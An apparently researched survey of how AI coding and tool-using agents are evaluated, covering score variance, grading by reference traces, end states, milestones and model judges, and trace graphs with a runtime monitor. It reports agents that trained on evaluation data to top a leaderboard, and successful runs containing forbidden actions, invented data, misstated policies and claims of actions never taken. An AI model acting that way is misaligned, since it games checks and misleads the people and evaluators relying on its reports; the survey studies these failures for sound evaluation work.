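A user benefits from a high pass@5 only if something can pick out the successful run. SWE-bench Verified does this with hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a task with a usable check. Agents improved the code that trains a model to predict late flights. They could score their code on one set of flights, and the researchers scored the final version on a million others. Choosing the best of three runs raised the median AUROC by 0.0081 over a single run, a modest but reliable gain.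 However, ten of the 312 runs had broken the task's data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Such a run could easily have the highest score in its group of three, so the researchers rejected these runs before choosing.

### How a steady average can hide unstable tasks

Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent solves task i. Its run on that task adds either 1 or 0 to the total, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the tasks are independent, these variances add up, so for N tasks

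standard deviation of a one-sweep score = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

With 500 tasks at pᵢ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the score is √125 / 500, or 2.2 percentage points. Each task's outcome is a coin flip with a standard deviation of 50 points, but the average over 500 tasks looks fairly stable.

Three different agents could all average 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving each task, so its score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The second always solves the same 250 tasks and never solves the other 250, so its score never changes. The third always solves 125 tasks, never solves another 125, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 250, so its score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. One sweep of each agent isn't enough to tell them apart.

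The formula also converts a measured standard deviation into an equivalent number of coin-flip tasks. The median standard deviation among the 12 configurations was 1.5 points, which is what 225 coin-flip tasks out of 500 would produce if the agent's results on the other 275 never varied.

*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, reports a case of this kind. Five repetitions with the model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet only 15 of the 32 test cases passed every time. One failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some repetitions and failed in others.

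Scores on a single task can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model was more consistent but less useful, scoring 0.10 in all three of its runs.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on each task with (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They found that consistency remained low across all 15 models they tested, including recent ones, even though accuracy had risen.

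### How many sweeps a 2-point difference needs

Suppose two agents complete n sweeps each, and σ is the standard deviation of a one-sweep score. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Under the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times that size. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference Δ must be larger by another 0.84 times. This gives

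n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the right-hand side is 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine sweeps, or 9,000 runs for the pair. Halving Δ quadruples the number of sweeps needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of sweeps per agent for the lowest, median and highest σ in their data.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
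| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same arithmetic shows that one sweep per agent is not enough to reliably compare agents of similar ability. If σ is 1.5, two equally good agents will score at least two points apart about 35% of the time, and an agent that is truly two points better will still finish behind about 17% of the time. The true difference must be about six points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

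Nine sweeps is a little optimistic, because the formula assumes σ is known. If the researchers have to estimate it from the same sweeps, they need about one more. The estimate of 1.5 points is also rough, since ten sweeps with that standard deviation are compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to well above 2. But with 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation can't exceed 2.2 points, so 20 sweeps per agent would be enough even in the worst case.

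A better estimate of σ needs no extra runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance on each task and averaging the results, instead of comparing the totals of whole sweeps. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs of each, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the per-task estimate.

Wang's main point places a more serious limit on the power analysis, because more sweeps reduce prediction noise but not data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since 500 other GitHub issues would have given a different score. Nine sweeps can therefore show that one agent is better on these 500 issues, which is a narrower claim than being better at repairing software.

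For a single agent, the two kinds of noise can be about equal. DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% in R2E-Gym implies a total standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, for one sweep. Variation between sweeps contributes a standard error of 1.5 points. Because the variances add, data noise also contributes about 1.5 points.

Comparisons between agents usually have less data noise, because both agents face the same tasks and subtracting their results task by task cancels much of the difference in difficulty. Wang found that prediction noise then typically exceeds data noise. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between models trained from the same starting point, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. In a case like that, averaging 36 runs per task would shrink the total error to about a quarter.

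A team that cares about one task of its own can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight task, using the newer open-weight models GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Scores from repeated runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination.

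### The cost of repeating runs

The 40,000 runs by Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview took about 3,500 hours on A100 graphics processors, or just over five minutes per run. At that rate, running two agents through the full benchmark nine times each would take nearly 800 processor-hours, which is a lot for a university group but little for a large AI company.

The strongest current models cost much more. Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that the model averages $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the firm's own mix of tests. SWE-bench tasks may well be cheaper, but at that price the 9,000 runs for a 2-point difference would cost about $239,000, and the 36,000 runs for a 1-point difference about $955,000.

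Evaluators can save money by giving most repeat runs to unstable tasks, which the agent solves only some of the time, because a task it always or never solves adds nothing to the sum in the formula. A few initial sweeps identify the unstable tasks only roughly, since an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it in all of its first three sweeps about half the time. If the choice between two agents doesn't depend on a couple of points, two or three sweeps may be enough.

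### Newer models and their published scores

All three models in the 60,000-run study were open-weight, and the best configuration averaged 63.8%. R&D World (2026) listed higher scores on the same benchmark in June 2026, with 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. At 95%, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point per sweep. Noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the differences people want to measure also get smaller.

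Neither scaffold in the study shortened its history. Many production agents use compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the context with a summary when the context grows too long. Summaries from different runs can omit different facts, so compaction might increase the variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues left that question to later work.

Faulty tests may also have inflated the variation. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. Runs that fix the bug can therefore pass or fail such a test depending on whether the model guesses the name.

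Developers of leading models sometimes average repeated sweeps. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives averages over five trials unless it states otherwise. Even so, the half-point gap between the two on SWE-bench Verified is within the noise, as expected for two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic took competitors' figures from those companies' own publications and didn't rerun the tests.

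Repeating trials can't correct for differences in test conditions, because five trials on the same machines would all share any shift in score those machines cause. ZenML, summarising research by Anthropic, reports that infrastructure choices alone could shift scores by several points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

Entries on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard have one answer per task, as Wang notes, while Epoch AI describes Terminal-Bench scores as generally averages over several repetitions. Wang objects that Terminal-Bench's error bars cover only prediction noise, although the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks and data noise could be large. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a margin of about six points either way for each model on its software benchmark. Fable 5's lead, 65.5% to 45.3%, is far outside those margins, but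 the next four models score between 45.3% and 40.8%, which is too close to rank them with margins that wide.

Averaging makes a score more precise but doesn't show how reliable the agent is on any one task. A developer who has completed five sweeps can already compute pass^5 and could publish it beside the average.

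## Grading runs that take different correct paths: reference matching, end-state checks and TRACE

All of these success rates depend on a rule for deciding whether a run succeeded. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests. Tasks such as moving a meeting or rebooking a flight usually have no test suite, and two correct runs can take different steps, so the evaluator has to choose which differences count.

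### Comparing a run with a reference

LangChain's AgentEvals package automatically compares new runs with a recorded reference trace. LangChain's *Agent Evals* guide defines four modes for this comparison. The table applies them to run B of the meeting task, with run A as the reference.

| Mode | What the new run must contain | Run B, arguments ignored | Run B, exact arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
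| Strict | The same tool calls in the same order | Fail | Fail |
| Unordered | The same tool calls in any order | Fail | Fail |
| Subset | No calls beyond those in the reference | Fail | Fail |
| Superset | At least the calls in the reference | Pass | Fail |

Run B fails the strict and unordered modes because it has seven calls and run A has four. It fails subset mode because it calls find_contact, which run A never called. Superset mode allows extra calls, so it accepts run B if the evaluator ignores arguments.

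By default, two calls match only if they use the same tool with identical arguments. Run A's message to Ana gave the time as 10:00 and run B's gave it as 11:30, so the messages don't match, although both were correct. Exact matching would also reject a message that gave the right time in different words, such as "We're now meeting at 10 on Friday" instead of "Your meeting has moved to Friday, 10:00".

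The package's page, *AgentEvals*, lists several ways to relax argument matching. A developer can ignore arguments, or accept a call whose arguments are a subset or superset of the reference's. For a single tool, the developer can also list the fields that must match or write a function to compare the arguments.

If the evaluator compares only the recipient of send_message and keeps exact matching for the other tools, Run B passes superset mode, but for the wrong reason. Run A moved the meeting to 10:00, so the evaluator looks for an update_event call with that time and finds Run B's failed call at step 4. It counts the call that moved the meeting to 11:30 as an extra. Run B would still pass if the agent had given up after the failure and told Ana the wrong time. A custom function can't catch this because it receives the calls' arguments but not their results.

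Strict mode has the same gap. Suppose run C makes run A's four calls with identical arguments, but update_event returns an error and the agent tells Ana 10:00 anyway. Strict mode allows message content to differ, including tool results, so run C passes the strictest check in the package, which run B fails.

The verdict also depends on which correct run the developer recorded as the reference. If the reference were run B and arguments were ignored, run A would fail superset mode and pass subset mode.

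Matching makes most sense when the path is part of the requirement. LangChain's example is an agent that must look up a policy before it authorizes an action. Matching is fast, needs no model calls and returns the same result every time. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, uses call matching only for tasks with one fixed operation. It checks the database when several paths are valid, and applies a rubric (a list of written criteria) when the agent's conduct matters, such as whether it asks the user to clarify.

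### Checking what the run left behind

An end-state check tests the result and ignores the path. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks come with hand-written assertions about the final database, which must all hold if the agent did the task correctly. For the meeting, one assertion could be that the event is now in a Friday slot that was free, and another that Ana received a message with that time. Runs A and B would pass and run C would fail, regardless of which calls they made.

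*τ-bench* compares the whole database at the end of a run with a target state that annotators prepared. An unintended change, such as a second cancelled order, makes the two databases differ, so the run fails even if nobody foresaw that mistake. Assertions catch only what somebody thought to check, so AppWorld's tests also look for changes outside the task, which the paper calls "collateral damage".

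Comparing whole databases has the opposite weakness of rejecting valid alternatives. If an annotator had set 10:00 as the target, run B would fail for booking 11:30, even though somebody else had already taken the 10:00 slot.

Neither design catches misconduct that leaves the database unchanged. An agent can read a private record, or tell a customer about a rule that doesn't exist, and still produce the right final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to check transcripts of τ-bench runs for six kinds of violation: forbidden actions, misstated policies, invented data, claims about actions the agent never took, ignored preferences and unanswered questions.

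| Agent, on retail tasks | Succeeded by the benchmark's check | Succeeded with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

On retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of an agent's successful runs contained at least one violation. Mistral dropped from second place to last on the retail tasks, mostly because it invented details and broke policy.

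Cao and colleagues read all 131 successes that GPT-5 had flagged on the airline tasks and confirmed 94–95% of them. Because they read only flagged runs, they can't tell how many violations GPT-5 missed, and the true share could be higher. But their rule disqualifies a run for any violation, even though a misdescribed fare rule is less serious than an unauthorized refund. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

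End-state checks also fail correct runs when the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect keys and contradictory policies. Cao and colleagues' counts imply 200 airline runs per agent, or four on each of 50 tasks, so their airline figures probably include some of the faulty tasks. Cao and colleagues also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out a confirmed action. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, included corrections to existing tasks in τ³-bench, its 2026 release.

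### Milestones in a partial order

An evaluator can also require or forbid certain events and leave the rest of the path open. ToolSandbox, a benchmark released by Apple researchers in 2024, does this with milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The designer puts the milestones in a partial order, so some must happen before others, but not every pair has a fixed order.

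For the meeting, the milestones could be:

- a: the agent has Ana's address
- s: the agent has Friday's free slots
- u: the meeting is in a free Friday slot
- m: Ana has a message with the new time

The constraints are s before u, u before m, and a before m. They allow three orders, because the agent can get the address at any point before the message. The agent can make any number of other calls in between. Runs A and B both pass, and the failed call in run B gets no credit because it doesn't bring about u. Run C never reaches u. A minefield could cover changes to any other meeting.

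Someone has to write the milestones for each task and can easily include an unnecessary step. An agent that tried 10:00 without listing the slots and succeeded would miss s, even though the user got what they wanted. Dropping s fixes that case. In general, a milestone is safest when it describes a result the user needs or a rule the agent must follow.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a language model for part of the grading. For each step of an agent operating a computer, the model identifies the subgoals that the step targets and judges whether it advances or completes them. Runs can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. A subgoal counts as complete if at least one step completed it, so the verdict stays the same even if a later step undoes the work, an error that an end-state check would catch.

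### TRACE: grading without a reference

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, present TRACE, a method for grading the steps of a ReAct run with neither a reference trace nor hand-written milestones. It represents step t as (thₜ, aₜ, iₜ, oₜ), which are the thought, the tool, the tool's input and the observation. An evidence bank collects everything except the thoughts:

Eₜ = {e₁, …, eₜ}, where eₜ = (aₜ, iₜ, oₜ)

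A language model, the evaluator, uses the bank to produce three scores.

The efficiency score applies to runs with a correct final answer. The evaluator picks E_min, the smallest part of the evidence bank Eₙ that is enough to deduce the answer, and the score is |E_min| / |Eₙ|. If an agent collected five pieces of evidence but needed only four, it scores 0.8.

To measure hallucination, the evaluator checks whether each thought thₜ follows from Eₜ₋₁, all the evidence gathered before that step. The score is the share of steps whose thoughts don't follow from that evidence.

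Adaptivity measures how an agent responds to a tool failure in its next step. That step scores 1 if the agent acknowledges the failure in its thought and chooses a sensible alternative action, and 0 if, for example, it keeps calling the broken tool.

Run A has an efficiency of 4/4. In run B, the evaluator could discard the failed update and the outdated list of slots before it, which leaves 5/7, or 0.71. But the agent couldn't have known that somebody was about to take the slot. The score measures waste in hindsight, so it doesn't separate bad choices from bad luck. It also measures each run only against that run's own steps. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't look for the shortest possible route, so a roundabout run in which every step depends on the one before can still score 1.

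For the hallucination score, Kim and colleagues count a thought as hallucinated if it relies on the model's own knowledge, even when that knowledge is correct. This makes sense for testing whether an agent uses its tools, but it isn't what most people mean by "hallucination".

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues started with GTA, a benchmark of questions about images and other files that has one reference trace per question. GPT-4o reordered the steps wherever the order didn't matter, then inserted wasted steps, false thoughts or failed tools. Three models checked the results, and only traces that all three accepted stayed in the set. A person who reviewed a sample agreed 98.79% of the time. The final set, Meta-GTA, has 761 traces: 168 clean, 171 inefficient, 251 hallucinated and 171 that test adaptivity.

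The table shows how accurately each evaluator labelled the steps, first when it read the plain trace and then with TRACE.

| Evaluator | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 |
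| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

The bank helped most with efficiency, and the weakest evaluators gained the most from it. But the absolute figures are less impressive than they look, because most steps contain no flaw. If each trace had four steps and each flawed trace had one bad step, an evaluator that flagged nothing would be right on about 94% of steps for efficiency and 92% for hallucination. Precision and recall would have been more informative.

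The clean traces that differ only in the order of their calls provide better evidence. A good evaluator should give all of them an efficiency near 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, TRACE averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the ones before, averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. With the other large evaluators, TRACE averaged between 94.3 and 96.9. TRACE therefore rarely penalizes an agent for doing independent steps in a different order, while reference matching in strict mode always does.

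Kim and colleagues then graded nine agents on GTA. Three had almost the same overall accuracy (52.8% for GPT-4.1, 52.6% for o3-mini and 52.0% for Qwen-72B), but their adaptivity scores averaged 0.81, 0.63 and 0.80 respectively. Qwen's efficiency score was 0.944 and GPT-4.1's was 0.933, but different evaluators' scores for GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.896 to 0.966. The difference is therefore weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' claim that Qwen is more efficient. The adaptivity gap between o3-mini and the other two is larger, but it may rest on few cases, since all four evaluators' scores for o3-mini are multiples of 1/22.

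An agent can also get a good process score by doing very little. Mistral-7B tended to stop when it couldn't proceed, so three of the four evaluators gave it the best possible hallucination score, even though its overall accuracy was 1.5%. All these agents are now old, and the inserted flaws are probably easier to spot than the mistakes current agents make.

### Models that read whole traces

TRACE is one kind of model judge, which is a language model that grades an agent's work. Simpler judges see only the request and the final reply, and their scores can be badly misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds that left the reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But it received the same input for the faulty and clean versions of each run,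 so it must have flagged clean runs at the same rate and could not have detected the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

Real traces are harder to grade because they can exceed a model's input limit, and the few lines that matter may be far apart. In *AgentCompass*, a paper from the company FutureAGI, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) rebuild the trace as a tree that shows which operation started which. The judge reads the tree as a numbered outline with details below it. It plans which parts to examine, examines them, then groups the errors, scores the run and writes a summary. The system also saves findings from earlier traces to use in later ones.

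*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the trace instead. It turns the trace into a three-column table of thoughts, actions and observations, and condenses any entry above a set length. One model then diagnoses each run, and another combines the diagnoses into a report. Yang and colleagues compared TraceSIR with Claude Code on 150 failed runs of GLM-4.6, using Claude Opus 4.6 in both systems. Experts who didn't know which system had written which report gave TraceSIR 81 out of 100 and Claude Code 66 on research runs, 77 and 74 on customer-service runs, and 89 and 77 on coding runs.

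A model judge also scored those reports, and it put the two systems only 1.3, 3.3 and 0.7 points apart. Its scores barely reflected the differences of 15 and 12 points that the experts saw. These scores also measure how useful a report seems, not whether it found the right error.

Researchers use TRAIL to test whether a judge can identify the location and kind of each error in a trace. People marked 841 errors in its 148 real traces, of which 117 come from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and 31 from coding tasks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's system, Sauron, searches the trace with small queries and checks each claim against the source before it counts towards a verdict.

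| Judge | Location, GAIA | Location and kind, GAIA | Location, coding | Location and kind, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| AgentCompass (2025) | 66% | 24% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one pass (2026) | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Sauron (2026) | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The two papers may match locations slightly differently, so small differences between the two years' results mean little. Even so, a much newer model reading the trace in one pass did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The judge's search method made more difference than its model. AgentCompass ran on FutureAGI's own model, and Kartik and colleagues didn't test that model without the tree and the memory, so it's unclear how much the restructuring contributed.

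Some of the disagreement with human markings may not be the judge's fault. Kartik and colleagues show several errors that the annotators missed. People also differ over what counts as an error. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to TraceSIR, separates anomalies, such as a repeated tool call, from errors that contributed to the failure. Run B's second get_free_slots call would be at most an anomaly.

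Judges do much better on narrow questions. Sanayei and colleagues collected human verdicts on 2,586 criteria, such as whether the agent consulted a certain account, for 100 personal-assistant runs by Claude Opus 4.8. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged failures that were real with the share of real failures the judge flagged. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96. Gandalf, which inspects the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92, and a judge that saw only the agent's response scored 0.65. All but three of Sauron's 65 disagreements with people were about how to read the criterion, not what had happened.

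On a separate set of 637 inserted faults, Sauron caught 97% and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf caught 52% and wrongly flagged 43%. With the full trace, Gandalf caught 74% and wrongly flagged 7%, but it still did worse than chance when the agent's claims contradicted the final state. Catching those cases requires comparing the trace with the end state.

For a current model grading short runs, reading the trace selectively mainly saves money. When Sanayei and colleagues put the whole trace into Sauron's context, F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled. When they removed access to the trace, F1 fell by 0.15. Their typical run had only about 53 recorded events, and the results could be different for longer runs.

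Published agreement rates need some care. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria for phone agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports 77.6% agreement between a trace-reading judge and a programmatic check of whether answers were grounded in tool results. Those figures look fairly close until chance enters the calculation. Cohen's kappa does this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

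where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the programmatic check 20.9%, so two graders who said yes at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore only 0.09, compared with 0.89 for iPrefBench. *AgentLTL* suggests that the judge treated the programmatic check as necessary but not sufficient. The percentages don't bear this out, because they imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, and so most of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the check.

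A judge that works for one agent may not work for another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 human-labelled runs, and none was consistently best. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so an evaluator can't in general assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the new agent's own runs. *Counsel* (2026) puts the time to annotate one SWE-bench trace at about two hours, so a sample of 50 would take about 100 hours.

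## Graphectory: building a graph from one run, after it ends or while it continues

A judge can find an error in one trace, but learning how an agent usually works requires comparing hundreds of traces, which is slow by hand. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 traces from three coding agents and labelled by hand every action they couldn't classify from its tool name. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this manual work with fixed rules and analysed 4,000 traces within four minutes.

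The rules turn a trace into a graph called a Graphectory and then into a short string called a Langutory. Each run gets its own graph, whereas GraphACM merges repeated runs of a task and TraceGraph pools runs from many models.

### From steps to a graph

Each node in a Graphectory is a distinct action, identified by its type and arguments. If the agent repeats an action with the same arguments, the existing node records the new step number, whether the action succeeded this time, and what it returned. If the agent runs several shell commands in one step, each command is treated as a separate action.

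The graph is G = (V, TE ⊎ SE), where V is the set of nodes and TE and SE are sets of edges. Temporal edges (TE) lead from each action to the next one the agent took. Structural edges (SE) lead from an action on a container to an action on something inside it, such as from viewing a directory to viewing a file in it.

Run B of the meeting task has seven calls, but its graph has only six nodes. Both get_free_slots calls are for Friday, so they share a node, but the two update_event calls have different times, so each has its own. The temporal edges go from get_free_slots to the failed update and back, which makes a cycle.

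A cycle shows that the agent repeated an action, but not that the repetition was pointless. In run B, the second look at the calendar returned a different answer.

### Labelling the phases

Graphectory also assigns each action a phase. For software repair, the phases are localization (finding the faulty code), patching (changing it) and validation (checking the change). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently assigned phases to the available commands, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. Some commands always belong to the same phase, while the phase of others depends on whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything.

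| Action | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Create or edit any other file | Patching | Patching |
| Read or search a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Read or search any other file | Localization | Localization |
| Run Python or a test | Localization | Validation |

Actions that fit no phase, such as submitting the patch, count as "general".

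These rules label an action's purpose based on its position in the run, and they can mislabel it. If the first patch fails and the agent runs a new test to look for the real fault, the rules label the test as validation, although the agent is still trying to localize the fault. If the agent rereads the application's code to check its edit, they label that step as localization.

To make the Langutory, the program reads the phases in order, leaves out the general actions, and writes each unbroken stretch of one phase as a letter with its length. For example, two localization steps, one patch and three validation steps become L₂PV₃.

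### Two repairs of django-10973

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with django-10973, an issue from SWE-bench Verified. The fix belonged in client.py, a file in the PostgreSQL part of the web framework Django. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for coding agents, resolved the issue with each of two models, which wrote almost the same patch.

| | With Devstral-small | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
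| Finding the fault | Steps 1–5: finds client.py and writes a test that reproduces the bug | Steps 1–6: enters the wrong directory, goes back up, then finds client.py |
| Changing the code | Steps 6–10: makes three edits, then tries the same failing edit twice. Steps 11–12: looks at the file again and edits another block | Step 7: makes one edit |
| Checking the change | Step 13: runs its test | None |
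| Nodes and temporal edges | 13 and 14 | 9 and 8 |
| Langutory | L₅P₅LPV | L₆P |

Both runs receive the same pass mark. DeepSeek-V3 took fewer steps and never repeated an action, but it checked its patch only by reasoning about it. Devstral wasted steps on a failing edit but tested the result. Neither agent ran the project's existing tests, which could have shown whether its patch broke something else.

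So which run looks better depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3's run looks better by the graph's size and loops, but Devstral's looks better by the string, because SWE-agent's instructions tell the model to test its fix. The string also leaves out some of the waste. P₅ doesn't show that two of the five edits failed, but the graph does.

### 4,000 repairs

The full study covered all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with four models in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, another open-source scaffold. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) gives the average number of nodes per graph, excluding 27 runs with empty traces.

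| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 59.9 |
| Devstral-small | 23.5 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

Devstral's graphs were three times as large in OpenHands as in SWE-agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers trained it in OpenHands, which also gives the model more detailed instructions.

Unresolved issues produced larger graphs than resolved ones, with more back edges, which return to an earlier action. The difference was statistically significant for most combinations of model and scaffold, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which explored widely and tested repeatedly in both successful and failed runs. Harder issues also produced larger graphs, so difficulty may explain part of the link between large graphs and failure.

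Successful runs almost always ended in validation (V), while failed runs often ended in localization (L) or patching (P). To find typical strategies, Liu and colleagues looked for the longest phase patterns shared by at least 30% of a group's runs. For Devstral in SWE-agent, the main pattern on easy issues it resolved was L₂PV. On hard issues it failed to resolve, the main pattern was L₃(PV)⁴, which includes four rounds of patching and validation.

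However, an orderly pattern doesn't guarantee a correct fix. Successful and failed runs had the same main pattern for DeepSeek-V3 in OpenHands on medium issues (L₂PV) and for DeepSeek-R1 in SWE-agent on easy issues (LPV). An agent can find the wrong fault, patch it, write a test that passes, and produce the same string as an agent that repaired the bug.

The researchers also read a 15% sample of the graphs for signs of waste and defined nine patterns to search for in the rest. One is viewing overlapping parts of the same file, and another is replacing a piece of text with itself. In "UnresolvedRetry", an agent keeps making failed edits to one file. Devstral did this 183 times in one run, until it reached the cost limit.

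Successful runs contained such patterns too, though less often. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved more issues than the weaker models but showed more of the patterns classed as wasteful searching. Some of that searching probably helped it understand the code. A developer can use a count of these patterns to choose which runs to read, but not to determine how many steps the agent could safely have skipped.

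Jyu and colleagues built a browser tool for such reading. It colours the nodes by phase and shows the original thought, action and result when the user clicks on one. A node can have two colours, for example if the agent ran the same script before and after its patch. Five people used the tool to look for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times, and gave 21 correct answers out of 25, compared with 2 out of 25 in SWE-agent's text viewer. The comparison may have favoured the browser tool, because everyone used the text viewer first and the tasks suited visual search. The test shows that the tool makes repetition easy to find, but nobody had to explain why a run had failed.

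### Stepping in during a run

The rules need only the steps taken so far, so a program can update the graph and string after every step. AgentWeave and Autellix also build graphs at run time, but they use them to schedule agents' work. Liu and colleagues use their graph to correct the agent, and their monitor for SWE-agent checks for three problems.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
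| Plan violation | The agent patches before localizing, or submits without validating | Remove the step from the history and send a message |
| Oscillation | The agent repeats an action or a cycle of actions without progress | Remove the step from the history and send a message |
| Stagnation | The agent spends at least five steps searching without an edit | Keep the step and add a message |

When the monitor removes a step, it restores the graph and string to their earlier state. When the agent stagnates, the monitor keeps the history because no single step caused the problem and the model may still need what it has read. The messages are templates. One tells the agent that it is repeating a cycle and should summarize the failure and choose "one decisive next step". The monitor adds less than 10 milliseconds and makes no model calls.

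The researchers took 153 problematic runs by three models and reran the same issues three times without the monitor. In 86 cases, the problems persisted in at least two of the three reruns. The researchers then ran the agent on these 86 cases with the monitor on.

| Model | Cases | Resolved | Average steps | Oscillation | Plan violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
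| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

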